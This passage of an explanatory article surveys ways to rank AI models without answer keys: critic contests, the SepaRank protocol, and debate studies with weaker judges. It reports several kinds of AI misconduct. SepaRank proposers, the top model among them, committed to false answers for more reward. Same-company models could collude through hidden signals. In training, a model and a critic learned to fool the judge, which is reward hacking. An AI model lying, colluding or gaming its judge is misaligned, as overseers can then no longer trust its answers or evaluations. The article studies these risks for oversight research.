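To test whether judges need to be as able as the contestants, Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn. The rankings for answering hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 or higher, and with GPT-3.5 as the judge the ranking stayed the same. However, people had settled so few of the disputes that replacing them probably couldn't have changed the ranking much.

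A separate check used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, to estimate which answers and criticisms were right. By its estimates, GPT-3.5 was right in only 16 per cent of its own answers but about 95 per cent of its judgements as a critic. Easy cases may explain some of the critic's success, since a critic that accepts every answer will usually be right if most of the answers are correct. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that finding mistakes is much easier than avoiding them.

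An argument can survive criticism for years and still be wrong. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood didn't find the mistake in it until 1890, and under the rules of this contest Kempe would have been the winner until then.

Marro and colleagues checked the surviving answers for errors by comparing 3,779 pairs of them, each pair answering the same question. In 160 pairs, or 4 per cent, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 per cent in pairs that included a GPT-3.5 answer, and at most 0.4 per cent in pairs from the four strongest models.

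They take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That may be true, but two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other. If all the critics share a mistake, they could vote down a correct answer, although having to name a specific error offers some protection.

One advantage of the method over an ordinary answer key is that organisers can rerun the old questions with stronger critics. If a new model finds a mistake that earlier ones missed, the organisers can correct the ratings without writing new questions.

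### Rewarding questions that divide the field

SepaRank, a protocol published in 2026, needs no judge at all. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer without showing it. Several other models, the solvers, each state a probability that the proposer committed to "yes". With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", each solver's penalty is:

(stated probability − committed answer)²

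Under this rule, solvers minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. A solver who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of "yes" and states a probability p has an expected penalty of 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p². This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Stating 1 would raise it to 0.30.

The proposer's reward is the variance of the solvers' stated probabilities, which measures how far apart they are. If two solvers give 0.9 and two give 0.1, the proposer earns 0.16. If all four give 0.5, it earns nothing. If a proposer asks whether a number it has secretly picked is odd, sensible solvers will all give 0.5, so questions about secrets should be worthless. The best questions are ones that some solvers can answer and others can't.

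The designers tested SepaRank on 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds. Each model proposed one question per round, and five of the others answered it. They ran the games in two versions, one with questions in ordinary English and one in which the proposer wrote a short program and asked whether it would return 1. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. It was often confidently wrong, and its average penalty of 0.388 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

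SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on other benchmarks, 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.70 with the AIME, a school mathematics contest. The designers describe the results as preliminary because they could afford only a few runs and the error ranges are wide. The wide range of models also raises the correlations, as in the mathematics experiment.

Most of the questions were not hard for people. One was whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana), and another was whether "strawberry" contains exactly three r's. The games therefore didn't test whether models can write questions that are too hard for people. The designers suggest choosing the strongest solvers more often as a game goes on, so that proposers have to write questions that only some of the best models can answer.

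### False answers that pay

More seriously, SepaRank does not require the committed answer to be true. In the version that uses programs, running them showed that the proposer had committed to the correct output in 87 per cent of cases. But false commitments earned the proposer 2.4 times as much as true ones. GPT-5.5, the top-ranked model, was also the least honest. It repeatedly used the same kind of program, sometimes with a true answer and sometimes with a false one.

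In SepaRank, a proposer can win by deliberately committing to a wrong answer, probably because the lie divides the solvers. Suppose a program clearly returns 1 and the proposer commits to 0. Solvers who read the program and trust the proposer say 0.95, while those who suspect a trick say 0.2. The proposer earns a reward for the difference, and each solver who read the program correctly and said 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.9.

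Predicting what others will do is arguably part of intelligence, as it is in poker, and the designers expect SepaRank to reward an understanding of other players. But this skill can have little to do with the question being asked. In an extra run in which models could think before answering, one proposer kept asking about the current year and always committed to "yes", whichever year it named. Kimi K2.7 noticed the habit and answered "yes" with certainty.

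The scores also depend on how developers train their models to behave. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than expected in the version with programs, mainly as a proposer. It committed to the true answer 97.5 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent of its programs had comments, many of which explained the calculation to the solvers. Being helpful and honest lowered its score but doesn't make it less intelligent.

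Models from the same company could also cheat. If a proposer used a particular word whenever it committed to "yes", related models could learn the signal and answer correctly while their rivals guessed. The proposer would be rewarded for the spread, and the related models for their accuracy. The designers reported no such signals, but a contest with money or prestige at stake would have to guard against them.

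### Do debates help a weaker judge?

Questions without checkable answers still need a judge, unless the organisers accept SepaRank's weaknesses. Models are fairly good judges when they have a complete answer key. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles written by people, three AI models marked the same 1,540 answers, and each pair agreed on 95 to 97 per cent of them. None favoured its own company's models by as much as one percentage point. With an earlier, fragmentary answer key, however, Claude Opus 4.8 had favoured its company's models by 1.4 points. A judge with no key could be even more biased.

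In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to help a weak judge. Two strong models argue for different answers, and the judge decides which is right. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In early experiments, debate mostly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, which is a different problem from judging an argument that is hard to follow.

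*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on people who judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debates were about ten technologies that few people know much about. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were either people or weaker models. Both studies compared debate with advice from a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

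| Judges | What they heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | One adviser | 61% | 60% |
| People, unfamiliar technologies | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, unfamiliar technologies | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar technologies | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar technologies | Debate | 85% | 79% |

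Debate helped people in both studies, and a single adviser didn't. But the judges in the second study chose between two options, so they would have got 50 per cent right by guessing. Their 58 per cent accuracy was better than where they started but still not reliable. Combining several people's votes, giving some more weight than others, raised accuracy to 65 per cent.

The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A panel of similar models may therefore be less reliable after a discussion than one would expect from its size.

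*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate works. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In one of these pairings, the judge could solve only about one in eight of the logic puzzles by itself.

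Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This result suits contests like Marro and colleagues', where the main evidence is one specific criticism. But with only five pairings, the conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the debate with a joint search for the truth. Two strong models that disagree look for exactly where they differ, and either can adopt the other's answer. Weaker judges then got 62 per cent right, compared with 49 per cent after an ordinary debate. But if both models settle on the wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. The method also assumes that the models are honest, and models competing in a ranking would have a reason not to be, because they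 could lose points by giving way.

Contestants can also learn to exploit a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solution. The rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning to fool the judge. When the researchers added a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when the rewards were based on the true answers.

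The critic learned to fool the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, even though many of the solutions must have been right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but they accept that a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real mistake. If debates decided which company had the best model, developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

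### Where people can no longer check

The evidence for all these methods comes from questions with known answers. Researchers can check a ranking against results from a mathematics contest because people wrote the answer key. Suppose one method rewards right answers and another rewards answers whose mistakes are hard to find. On textbook mathematics, the two would rank models almost identically, because critics catch most mistakes there. They would differ on problems where nobody can find the mistakes, and no existing benchmark could show which method was right.

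Experiments with weak judges are the best substitute so far. GPT-3.5 is far worse at mathematics than GPT-5.2, yet it could still settle disputes fairly well. The gap between the two models may resemble one that could open between people and machines. But the disputes were about established mathematics, which was probably in GPT-3.5's training data. A person judging a dispute about mathematics that a machine had just invented might not understand the terms.

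A ranking of machines also doesn't show how far any of them is above people. Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating changes none of the predicted results, as with the Epoch index, so the ratings can't be compared with human ability unless people take part. And people can only compete directly with machines that aren't too far ahead. A person rated 400 points below a machine should score 9 per cent against it, but a person rated 1,200 points below should score only 0.1 per cent.

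Organisers could compare people with the strongest machines through a chain of weaker ones, but errors would build up, as they do when testers link easy questions to hard ones. Even a precisely measured lead of 2,000 points would predict only who wins that kind of contest. For example, a person who joined a game of SepaRank might come last mainly because they didn't know the models' habits.
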